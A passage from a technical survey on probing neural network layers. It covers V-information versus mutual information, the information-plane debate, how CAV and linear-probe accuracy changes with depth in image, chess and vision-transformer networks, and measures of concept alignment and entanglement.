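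Their definition replaces the unlimited reader with a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor *f* takes the activations and gives a probability for each value of the concept. Its surprise at the true value is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to that value, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a great deal. *H*ᵥ(*C* | *T*) is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can reach, and *H*ᵥ(*C*) is the lowest it can reach without seeing the activations. The usable information, or "V-information", is the difference:

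*I*ᵥ(*T* → *C*) = *H*ᵥ(*C*) − *H*ᵥ(*C* | *T*)

Every permitted family of predictors must include the option of ignoring the activations, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains all possible predictors, usable information equals mutual information. For predicting a number with linear regression, it equals, up to a scaling factor, *R*², the share of variance explained. For predicting a yes-or-no concept using logistic regression with a free constant term, it cannot exceed mutual information, because the regression does as well as an unrestricted predictor without the activations, by matching the concept's overall frequency, and can do no better than one with them.

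Usable information can grow with depth because the network's layers may do computation that the reader isn't allowed to do. Xu and colleagues describe this growth as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, states that the growth does not violate the inequality. They differ only in wording, because the inequality applies to mutual information, which stays the same or falls with depth, and usable information is a different quantity.

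Whether usable information grows from one layer to the next therefore depends on the reader as well as the network. If the permitted family were large enough to run layer 2 and then apply a logistic regression, it could extract from layer 1 anything that a plain logistic regression can extract from layer 2, and the increase between the two layers would disappear. Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for reasonably simple families the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, while estimates of mutual information become unreliable when a layer has many activations.

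Comparing the information in two sources is fair only if the same kind of probe is used on both. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies a network that generates human movements in steps and estimates the final movement at each step. A linear probe on the last layer predicted how well balanced the final movement would be better than a direct calculation from the network's estimate did. The paper argues that this would show hidden information in the layer only if the probe also beat an equally flexible probe trained on the estimate, or added something to the estimate.

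### One concept through three layers

A small example shows that the two quantities can change differently from layer to layer. The input is two independent, fair random bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The concept is *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Layer 0 holds the two bits. Layer 1 holds two activations, *a*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *a*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Layer 2 keeps only *a*₂.

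| Layer 0 (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Concept | Layer 1 (*a*₁, *a*₂) | Layer 2 (*a*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The concept is 1 in two of four equally likely cases, so its entropy is 1 bit.

At layer 0, the two bits together determine the concept, and their mutual information with it is 1 bit. No straight line separates the two cases with the concept from the two without it. A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly. For example, predicting 1 whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 0.5 is wrong only for (1, 1).

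Logistic regression gets no usable information from this layer despite the 75% accuracy. Suppose it uses the sum 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1, which puts the same three cases on the right side. It gives the concept a probability of 0.27 for (0, 0), 0.73 for the two middle cases and 0.95 for (1, 1). The case it gets wrong, (1, 1), lies furthest from the boundary and so gets the most extreme probability. The surprise is 4.4 bits for this case and 0.45 bits for each of the others, an average of 1.44. A predictor that ignores the input and always gives a probability of 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit. No choice of weights gives a lower average, so the usable information is 0.

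At layer 1, *a*₁ − 2*a*₂ equals the concept in all four cases, so a linear classifier is right every time, and the surprise of a logistic regression approaches zero as its weights grow. The usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, although (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce the same activations. This reduces the layer's information about the input from 2 bits to 1.5, but the lost half bit was irrelevant to the concept.

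At layer 2, the value is 1 a quarter of the time, and the concept is then always 0. When the value is 0, three cases remain, two of which have the concept, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. A logistic regression can reproduce these probabilities arbitrarily closely, so it can recover all of this information. Its best accuracy is again three out of four.

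| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the concept | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Information usable by logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

Layer 0 contains the whole concept, and layer 2 contains less than a third of it. A researcher who measured only accuracy would find these two layers equal, and would see the concept appear at layer 1 and fade at layer 2. A small probe with two ReLU neurons could compute layer 1 from layer 0, so the three values for that probe would be 1, 1 and 0.31. The stronger probe removes the rise between layers 0 and 1, but the fall at layer 2 remains because no probe can recover information that the layer has lost.

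Single neurons follow the pattern that Amjad and colleagues found. Neither bit of layer 0 gives any information about the concept on its own, whereas *a*₁ alone gives the full bit.

### The information-plane dispute

Attempts to estimate and plot the mutual information at every layer of real networks led to a long dispute, mostly about how layers change during training. The dispute started with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who placed each layer on an "information plane". One axis is the layer's mutual information with the input, *I*(*X*; *T*), and the other is its mutual information with the correct label, *I*(*T*; *Y*).

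Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and a yes-or-no label. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which the layers slowly lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on new data instead of overfitting to their training examples.

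Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same compression with tanh. With ReLU, the information about the input only rose. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness, produced just as much compression in tanh networks. Among both the networks that compressed and those that didn't, some did well on new data and others did not.

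Saxe and colleagues traced the compression to the bins used to measure information. For example, a tanh neuron with a small weight early in training has outputs near zero, which fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over many bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two outermost bins, so the measurement falls to about 1 bit. The outputs within a bin still differ, and the next layer receives their exact values. When Saxe and colleagues used narrower bins near −1 and 1, the compression disappeared in most layers.

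Without bins or noise, there is usually no change to plot in *I*(*X*; *T*), the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a deterministic tanh network it is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is constant, because different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if they differ only in a distant decimal place. For 4,096 equally likely input patterns, it is 12 bits at every layer throughout training. Saxe and colleagues found nearly this when they used the computer's full numerical precision. Most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest and deepest ones dipped, close to the end of training.

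This also limits what mutual information can show about concepts. If every image in a test set produces a different pattern of activations at every layer, an unlimited reader can recognise the image from any layer and look up its label. By this measure, every concept is then fully present at every layer for that test set. Real networks come close to this even when their activations are measured very coarsely. Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only the sign of each activation in a convolutional network for digits, and nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern at all layers.

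Binning can also produce estimates that violate the data processing inequality. Layer 2 computes its activations from the exact values of layer 1, so a binned version of layer 2 may contain more information than a binned version of layer 1. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) mentions an analysis of VGG16 whose estimates satisfied the inequality at all but one layer. VGG16 is a chain of layers without skip connections, so the violation must be an estimation error.

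Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by building noise into the network. Each hidden neuron adds a small random number to its output, both during and after training, so very fine differences between activations are lost. On digits, networks with little noise made about as many errors as one without any. A noisy tanh network on the original task did show compression, which occurred when inputs of the same class moved so close together in a layer's space that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned measurements had been tracking this clustering. They also found that a constraint on the weights removed nearly all the compression, and that accuracy on new data was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. This is a small difference on one toy task, but it is the opposite of what the original theory would predict.

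The original idea holds up better for information that is irrelevant to the task. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not, and assumed a fixed amount of noise when calculating information. Total information about the input showed no compression, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell during training. A network can therefore lose information about a particular property without compressing its input overall.

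### Where recent work leaves the dispute

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoids the problem of infinite information by using networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. The estimates still need a lot of data. A layer of 10 such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, which is about the most that 10,000 test images can support. In wider layers, nearly every image has its own pattern, and the estimate gets stuck at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true value is. By this standard, many earlier analyses were unreliable, including one that used at most 60,000 images for layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns.

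Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks within the reliable range. In most experiments the layers became compressed, ending up with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. The rank correlation between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy on new images varied widely, from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and the design. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can become compressed by losing either irrelevant details or details that the task requires. Their networks were small, and they could measure only the narrowest layers, so the results may not apply to large networks.

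*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports the two phases during the training of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but did not reach the predicted compression. These models also compute continuous activations without built-in noise. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) point out that finite values on an information plane generally require an added choice, such as bins, noise or a particular estimator. The finding is therefore evidence about how the activations are organised under one such choice, and weaker evidence that the larger models literally lose information.

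The theory is also used in training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) train networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the class from those alone. They penalize the concept layer for keeping more information about the input than it needs. On photographs of birds, this raised the class accuracy of one such network from 71.8% to 74.1%, but on a dataset of animals, several versions became slightly less accurate.

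Other researchers have stopped trying to estimate mutual information and instead measure what a specified decoder can recover. Spiridonov and colleagues tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from that layer's output in nine image networks. They treat the result as a form of usable information. In seven of the networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one grid position, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. How much a layer compresses its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did, and layers that expand the number of channels lost almost nothing even late in the network. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes for the class improve with depth in similar deep image networks, so a layer's input can become harder to reconstruct while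 the class becomes easier to read.

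## CAV accuracy from layer to layer in image and game networks

Usable information about a concept can rise or fall from one layer to the next, so researchers have to measure the change in a trained network. They usually plot the accuracy of CAVs, or a similar probe score, for each layer. Scores for class labels and objects tend to rise towards the output, while scores for some simpler concepts stay level or fall.

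### Class labels and objects

Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe to each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks to classify images into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error then fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels in each block | Error at the first of these blocks | Error at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
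| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The greater width of the later blocks explains little of the improvement, although it gave their probes the advantage of up to eight times as many input values. The error fell by 63 points between the first block and the last, and 53 of those points came between blocks of equal width. The error rose only at block 8, where the number of channels doubled.

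Training requires the classes to be linearly separable only at the last layer, so the steady improvement before it is a by-product. Even with random weights, the probe error in a small digit-recognition network fell from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. Improvement is not guaranteed, however. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but their probes detected no useful signal in the skipped half.

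Class labels are a special case because the network trains on them. Kim and colleagues plotted CAV accuracy for other concepts. Accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but rose towards the output for objects and people. They treat such curves as rough lower bounds on what a layer has learned, presumably because a better classifier or more examples might raise the accuracy. Each test set was a third the size of the training set, so 100 training images would mean about 33 test images. An accuracy of 90% would then have a standard error of about 5 points, so small bumps in a single curve mean little.

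### Concepts that fill regions

A CAV works well only if a flat boundary separates the examples with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect such a boundary, even in a network that separates its classes perfectly. The last step of a classifier is linear, so training pushes the classes apart so that flat boundaries can separate them. Training isn't set up to do the same for a concept like "striped", which is never used as a label.

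In one hypothetical example, a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras has only two activations in its penultimate layer, and each class forms a tight cluster.

| Class | Position of the cluster | Formula for the class's logit | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | *a*₁ + *a*₂ | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | *a*₁ − *a*₂ | No |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | −*a*₁ − *a*₂ | Yes |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | −*a*₁ + *a*₂ | No |

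Every image gets a logit of about 2 for its own class and 0 or −2 for the others, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But the striped animals sit at opposite corners of a square, as in the XOR example, and no straight line can separate them from the other two.

The problem arises because the layer has only two activations. With a third, the four clusters could form the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a plane could separate any two of them from the rest. In general, a layer with at least n − 1 activations can avoid the problem for n clusters, provided that the clusters are tight and not specially aligned.

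Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close two activation vectors *a* and *b* are with a kernel:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−γ²‖*a* − *b*‖²)

This is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. A support vector machine then gives each example a weight α, which is zero for many of them, and classifies a new vector *a* by the sign of

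Σ αᵢ *k*(*a*, concept example *i*) − Σ αⱼ *k*(*a*, other example *j*) + constant

The sum of contributions from nearby examples determines whether the concept is present. The concept activation region (CAR) is the set of points where this sum is positive, and it can consist of separate pieces, such as the tiger and zebra corners.

Regions also have their own version of the TCAV score, called TCAR, which is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. On bird photographs, TCAR scores correlated at 0.86 with the true share of each class that had the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. Because TCAR estimates that share directly and TCAV doesn't, the lower correlation does not show that TCAV measures influence badly.

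Crabbé and van der Schaar compared region classifiers with linear ones in networks trained on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and 200 species of bird. At several layers of each network, they fitted both kinds to 200 examples with a concept and 200 without, then tested them on 100 new examples. The region classifiers were clearly more accurate, especially at the later layers. Their accuracy tended to rise with depth, while linear classifiers often did poorly where layers became narrow. The gap was small at the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, where the region classifiers averaged 89% and the linear ones 87%. In an Inception v3 network trained on the same birds, the region classifiers reached 93% at the penultimate layer, but at two earlier layers some concept classifiers did no better than chance.

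Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the gap with Cover's theorem, which implies that linear separation is usually easier in more dimensions. Their digit network narrows from 2,304 activations to 512, then 10, then 5. With 512 activations, a flat boundary can separate 400 points under any labelling, unless the points are specially aligned, but with 5 it can do so for only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. However, the theorem concerns the examples used for fitting, and a perfect fit to random labels would still give only 50% accuracy on new images. The theorem therefore explains low accuracy in narrow layers better than high accuracy in wide ones.

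The choice of concepts may also contribute to the rise. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes, so that the digits 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, for example, always count as having a loop. If a late layer groups images by digit, a region classifier can predict "loop" correctly from the digit alone. The same applies to *In Search of Meaning*, a pilot study by Bíla and Farkaš (2025), in which the accuracy of region classifiers rose towards the output of a three-layer digit network.

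### Layers of unequal size

Accuracies are hard to compare between layers of different sizes. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which was a quarter of those in the smallest layers but only 0.2% of the 426,320 in the largest. They concede that there was "no simple 'fair' solution". The probes still predicted the class more accurately at almost every successive layer.

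A probe has more features to use in a wide layer, but it can also overfit more easily when there are few examples. If the activations are flattened, the probe also has to learn to detect stripes in the top left corner separately from stripes in the bottom right. Pooling across positions removes this difficulty, so it could raise the probe's accuracy at an early layer without any change to the network.

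Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, show that a linear probe can lose accuracy at a narrow layer that still contains the concept. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on chess positions. The input had 768 numbers, the narrowest layer had 32, and the reconstruction was almost perfect. One concept was whether White's queen stood on its starting square, which is given by a single input number. During training, a linear probe for this concept became less accurate at the narrowest layer, while at the output the concept stayed as readable or became more so. The narrowest layer must have contained the information, because the later layers recovered it. A small neural network used as a probe followed the trend at the output much better than the linear probe did. A dip in linear accuracy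 at a narrow layer may therefore only mean that the network has encoded the concept more compactly.

### A texture concept that fades

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* gives the clearest example of two concepts whose probe accuracy changes differently across the layers of the same networks. The networks were ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, trained on a tenth of ImageNet. One concept was "snakes", covering 17 of the network's own classes. The other was "high-low frequency", a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. Averaged over five trained networks, probe accuracy for snakes rose all the way to the last layer, while accuracy for high-low frequency peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

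Differences in layer width probably do not explain the contrast. When the researchers limited every probe to the same small number of non-zero weights, the layers ranked in a similar order by accuracy. Probes they trained to distinguish high-low boundaries from ordinary ones were about 75% to 90% accurate, so the original probes were probably not just detecting edges.

The evidence for the fall is still weak. The test set for high-low frequency had 20 images, so each image accounts for 5 percentage points of accuracy, and averaging over five networks doesn't help much if all five were tested on the same 20 images. The choice of images may also favour the middle layers, because the researchers selected those that most strongly activated certain neurons in an intermediate layer of another network, InceptionV1. The concept is therefore by definition something an intermediate layer detects.

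### Chess concepts in twenty equal blocks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed all 20 blocks of the network. Every block has 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board, so unequal width does not affect the comparison between blocks.

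The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as threats and material, and wrote another 116 themselves. They trained each linear probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that left most of its weights at zero. For graded concepts, they report *r*², the share of variance the probe explains in new positions.

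| Concept | How readability changes with depth in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces each player has | High everywhere, including the input |
| Check and queen captures | Rises over the early blocks |
| Opponent threatens mate in one move | Rises throughout |
| Stockfish's overall score | Reaches an *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Peaks early, then drops sharply |

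A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at every block.

Each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop's move across the board. CAVs can therefore detect short-range captures in earlier layers than long-range ones, which is why average accuracy rises gradually over the early layers.

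The falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards these concepts after using them or encodes them in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. A third explanation is that later blocks could spread a concept over more activations, which makes it harder to detect because of the penalty on the probe's weights. For example, if one channel marks the square on which a queen can be captured, the probe needs a weight for every square, but the penalty may leave it with weights only for the most likely squares.

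The fall in readability for material may also reflect how the two engines score it. Stockfish's material score includes bonuses that depend on the position, and AlphaZero appears to value material differently. When McGrath and colleagues used the plain difference in piece counts instead, readability increased with depth.

In studies of other games, probe accuracy also peaks at different depths for different concepts. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) probed an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Concepts for short-term planning in the endgame were easiest to detect in the final layers, and those for long-term planning in the middle layers. In Go, according to a summary by Pálsson and Björnsson, linear probes were most accurate in earlier layers for simple patterns of stones and in later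 layers for concepts taken from human commentary.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers usually keep the same number of activations per token at every layer, so they too allow fairer comparisons between layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four of them, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They labelled each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words best matched the images that activated it most, and kept the most reliable labels, about 320 per layer. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Objects, animals and plants were small categories at first but came to dominate. The number of different concepts roughly doubled, partly because many neurons in early layers share a label. In one model, 19 neurons in the first layer were labelled "green".

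This result and Kim and colleagues' finding that colours remain readable throughout could both hold, even in the same network, though they seem to conflict. Dorszewski and colleagues counted neurons, whereas a linear classifier can detect colour by combining many neurons, even if none of them responds mainly to colour.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) instead looks at whole layers, averaging the token vectors at each layer of eleven image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector for other uses) and measuring how closely the colour structure of these averages matches a graded, human-like one. In nine of the encoders, the match became worse towards the output. The two exceptions were masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, and they also had the best match at nearly every depth. One of the four models Dorszewski and colleagues studied was an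 MAE, and its colour neurons almost vanished, as they did in the other three. A layer can apparently preserve colour structure without many neurons devoted to colour.

Probes for colour may also detect objects. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of five encoders to predict an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. When tested on kinds of object left out of the probes' training, they could recover the usual colour even from grey images. An increase in accuracy for "yellow" on ordinary photographs could therefore come partly from better recognition of objects.

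### Do the training labels explain the curves?

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* suggests that its two curves differ because training favours later layers that separate snakes, which are among the classes the network has to tell apart. High-low frequency is only an intermediate feature, which later layers combine with others to form features more closely related to the classes.

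With just two concepts, the study cannot rule out the simpler explanation that abstract concepts appear late and simple ones early. In chess, the difference in piece counts is about as simple as a concept can be, but it matters a great deal to the result of a game. In AlphaZero, this difference became easier to read at deeper layers, which favours relevance to the output over abstractness as the explanation. The colour results for the MAEs also support relevance, because an MAE has to reproduce the colours of the missing patches and its colour structure lasts to the end. The encoders differ in other ways, however, so the training task may not be the only cause.

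Other results fit only if "labels" includes anything that helps the network produce its output. AlphaZero never received labels for mate threats, and two of the four transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied trained without labels or captions, yet their object neurons still increased. Colours remained steadily readable in Kim and colleagues' networks, perhaps because colour helps to identify many classes. This broad definition risks making the idea circular, because any concept that remains readable can be called useful after the fact. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how well a concept predicts the correct output before looking at its curve.

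It would count against the explanation if a concept that the output requires became harder to read in layers closer to the output. The chess autoencoder comes close to this. It has to reproduce the queen's position, yet a linear probe reads that position less accurately in the middle of the network than at either end. Readability therefore does not rise steadily in every network, though the autoencoder is a special case because its middle layer is narrow. It would also count against the explanation if a concept with no bearing on the output kept getting easier to read. The increase would have to be larger than in an untrained copy of the network, because random weights alone can make a property easier to read.

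A more direct test would train two copies of one network on the same images, one to name the animals and the other to detect high-low frequency boundaries. If the explanation is right, the frequency concept should fade in the first network and stay readable through the last layer of the second. If it fades in both, or in neither, the labels are not the cause. None of the studies above changed the labels while keeping the images and architecture the same.

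## When a high CAV accuracy does not show the concept

Accuracy curves are evidence about a concept only if the classifier has learned that concept. Most photographs of horses also show grass, so a classifier trained to recognise horses could be right most of the time by detecting only grass. Its weight vector would then point towards grass. If that classifier were right 85% of the time on new images, researchers would usually conclude that the layer represents horses.

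Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term "concept alignment" for the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept, and describe two ways it can fail. If the layer has no information about the concept that a linear classifier can use, accuracy is low and the failure is easy to notice. The classifier can also learn something correlated with the concept instead, in which case accuracy can be high and doesn't reveal the failure. They investigated how serious this second failure is.

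### Classifiers that never saw the concept

They started from the ResNet-50 classifiers for 148 kinds of object described earlier, each trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. For every object, they then built a second CAV from images that did not contain it:

1. Train the ordinary classifier.
2. Run it on further images without the object, and keep those it wrongly labels as containing the object, until there are 50.
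3. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new images, half of which do contain the object.

The second classifier for "car" was therefore trained without any images of cars. Its positive examples tended to be street scenes with roads and buildings. These false-positive CAVs still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, or an angle of about 52 degrees. For comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

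The accuracy result is strong evidence that a classifier can score well without training on any examples of the concept. The similarity between the two CAVs is weaker evidence that ordinary CAVs are misaligned. The second classifier's training images all came from the positive side of the first classifier's boundary, so the second would partly reproduce the first's direction even if that direction were correct. For example, a perfectly aligned CAV for "dog" might misclassify wolves and foxes as dogs, and a CAV trained on those wolves and foxes would then point in roughly the same direction.

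Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by removing the shared part. They subtracted from the ordinary "car" CAV its component along the false-positive CAV, then generated artificial images that strongly activate each vector. The images for the ordinary CAV contained vegetation and road, which were much fainter after the subtraction. These images illustrate the problem for a handful of objects but do not measure it.

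With about 100,000 activations and only 100 training images, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so the perfect separation of all 148 training sets is not evidence about the concepts either. Some of the directions that fit depend on horses and some depend on grass. Testing on new images rules out directions that fit the training set by accident, but not those that depend on grass, because the new horses are also standing on grass.

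### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures that could reveal such a classifier. The first, "hard accuracy", is the classifier's accuracy after they replace the background of each test image with a random picture without the concept, so a classifier that relies on pasture should fail.

The second, the segmentation score, measures where the evidence for the concept comes from. A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each position on the layer's grid, with its constant term divided evenly among the positions. People had outlined the objects in these photographs, and the score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from positions inside the outline.

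The experiment compared several kinds of CAV, including one trained directly on the object outlines to predict whether the object is present at each grid position. The results are averages over five repetitions.

| Kind of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
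| Average of classifier and outline CAVs | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled activations | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled activations | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, to only 5 points above chance. Some of that drop may be due to the pasted pictures, which look unlike the photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. Even the CAVs trained on outlines, which should depend least on the background, reached only about 60%. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than their absolute accuracies.

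The segmentation score also works better for comparisons than as an absolute measure. A CAV that spread its evidence evenly over the image would get a score equal to the object's share of the image area, so 16% could be good for a small object and poor for a large one. At a late layer, each grid position also depends on a large part of the image, so evidence from a horse can show up at a position next to the horse.

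The third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δ is the resulting change in the activations and *v* is the CAV, then

robustness = 1 − average of |*v* · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

A score of 1 means that the change is perpendicular to the CAV. Most scores were above 0.95, but almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with 100,000 dimensions. A random direction would score about 0.997, higher than any of the CAVs scored on the background test. A high score therefore shows that a CAV is insensitive to irrelevant changes, but does not show that it responds to the concept.

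### A missing peak for dogs

TCAV scores are another way to check a CAV. More than a hundred of ResNet-50's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so moving the activations towards "dog" should favour those classes over the rest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used images of dogs to compute a score for every class. At their main layer, the scores averaged about 70% for the dog breeds and were close to 50% for most other classes. Most other layers gave similar results, but at several late layers the scores showed no significant peak for the dog breeds.

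They attribute the lack of a peak in some layers to poor alignment. Low readability seemed an unlikely cause because readability tends to rise with depth. They report no alignment scores for these layers, so their explanation is an inference. They also tried more training data, which helped only slightly. The layer they show for this test is a convolution inside a residual block, and the skip connection carries information around it. Some of the dog information that matters to the output may take that route, so the CAV could be well aligned and still have little effect.

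### Entangled concepts

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if it also responds to that concept. Under the strict definition in *Explaining Explainability*, the CAV for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every image with triangles scores higher along that CAV than every image without them. In practice, the paper mostly compares concepts by the cosine similarity of their CAVs.

To study entanglement under controlled conditions, the paper introduces Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four shapes with various colours and textures. It compares networks trained on three versions of the set. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles are red and nothing else is. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar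 in the first version, slightly similar in the second, and almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept in the third.

The example images explain much of this. The positive examples for "red" contain four red shapes, drawn from the combinations the dataset allows, so in the second and third versions they show only red triangles. Suppose a layer has two activations, the share of the shapes that are red and the share that are triangles, and the random images use all allowed combinations of the three colours and four shapes equally often. The second version allows nine combinations, of which one is red and three are triangles. The random images therefore average (1/9, 3/9), while the "red" examples are all at (1, 1). The difference of means is (8/9, 6/9), which scales to (0.8, 0.6) at unit length.

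| Version | Where red occurs | CAV for "red" | Sensitivity of a logit that depends only on triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On every shape | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | Only on triangles, which can have other colours | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 3 | Only on triangles, which are always red | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

The logit in the last column does not depend on colour, yet in versions 2 and 3 it appears to respond to red. This example exaggerates the tilt, because the real CAVs in version 2 were only slightly similar. But a TCAV score uses only the signs of the directional derivatives, so even a small tilt towards "triangle" can raise the score to 1 if the network's output does not depend on red.

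The trained networks showed this effect in the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. *Explaining Explainability* concludes that the network probably does not use red and that the score is misleading.

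Perfect accuracy does not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Perfect accuracy does rule out a network that requires red, because such a network would miss green and blue striped triangles. But red occurs only on triangles in this version, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Testing the network on striped red squares, which are not in the training set, would show whether it does this.

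Entanglement can also be negative. In the first version, a shape can have only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". This CAV therefore means something like "red, and not blue or green". In photographs, similarity between CAVs often reflects how the examples were put together. For ResNet-50, the CAV for "hedge" was among the most similar to the one for "sidewalk", and many of the hedges in the example images stood beside a path or road.

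### Negative examples in a melanoma classifier

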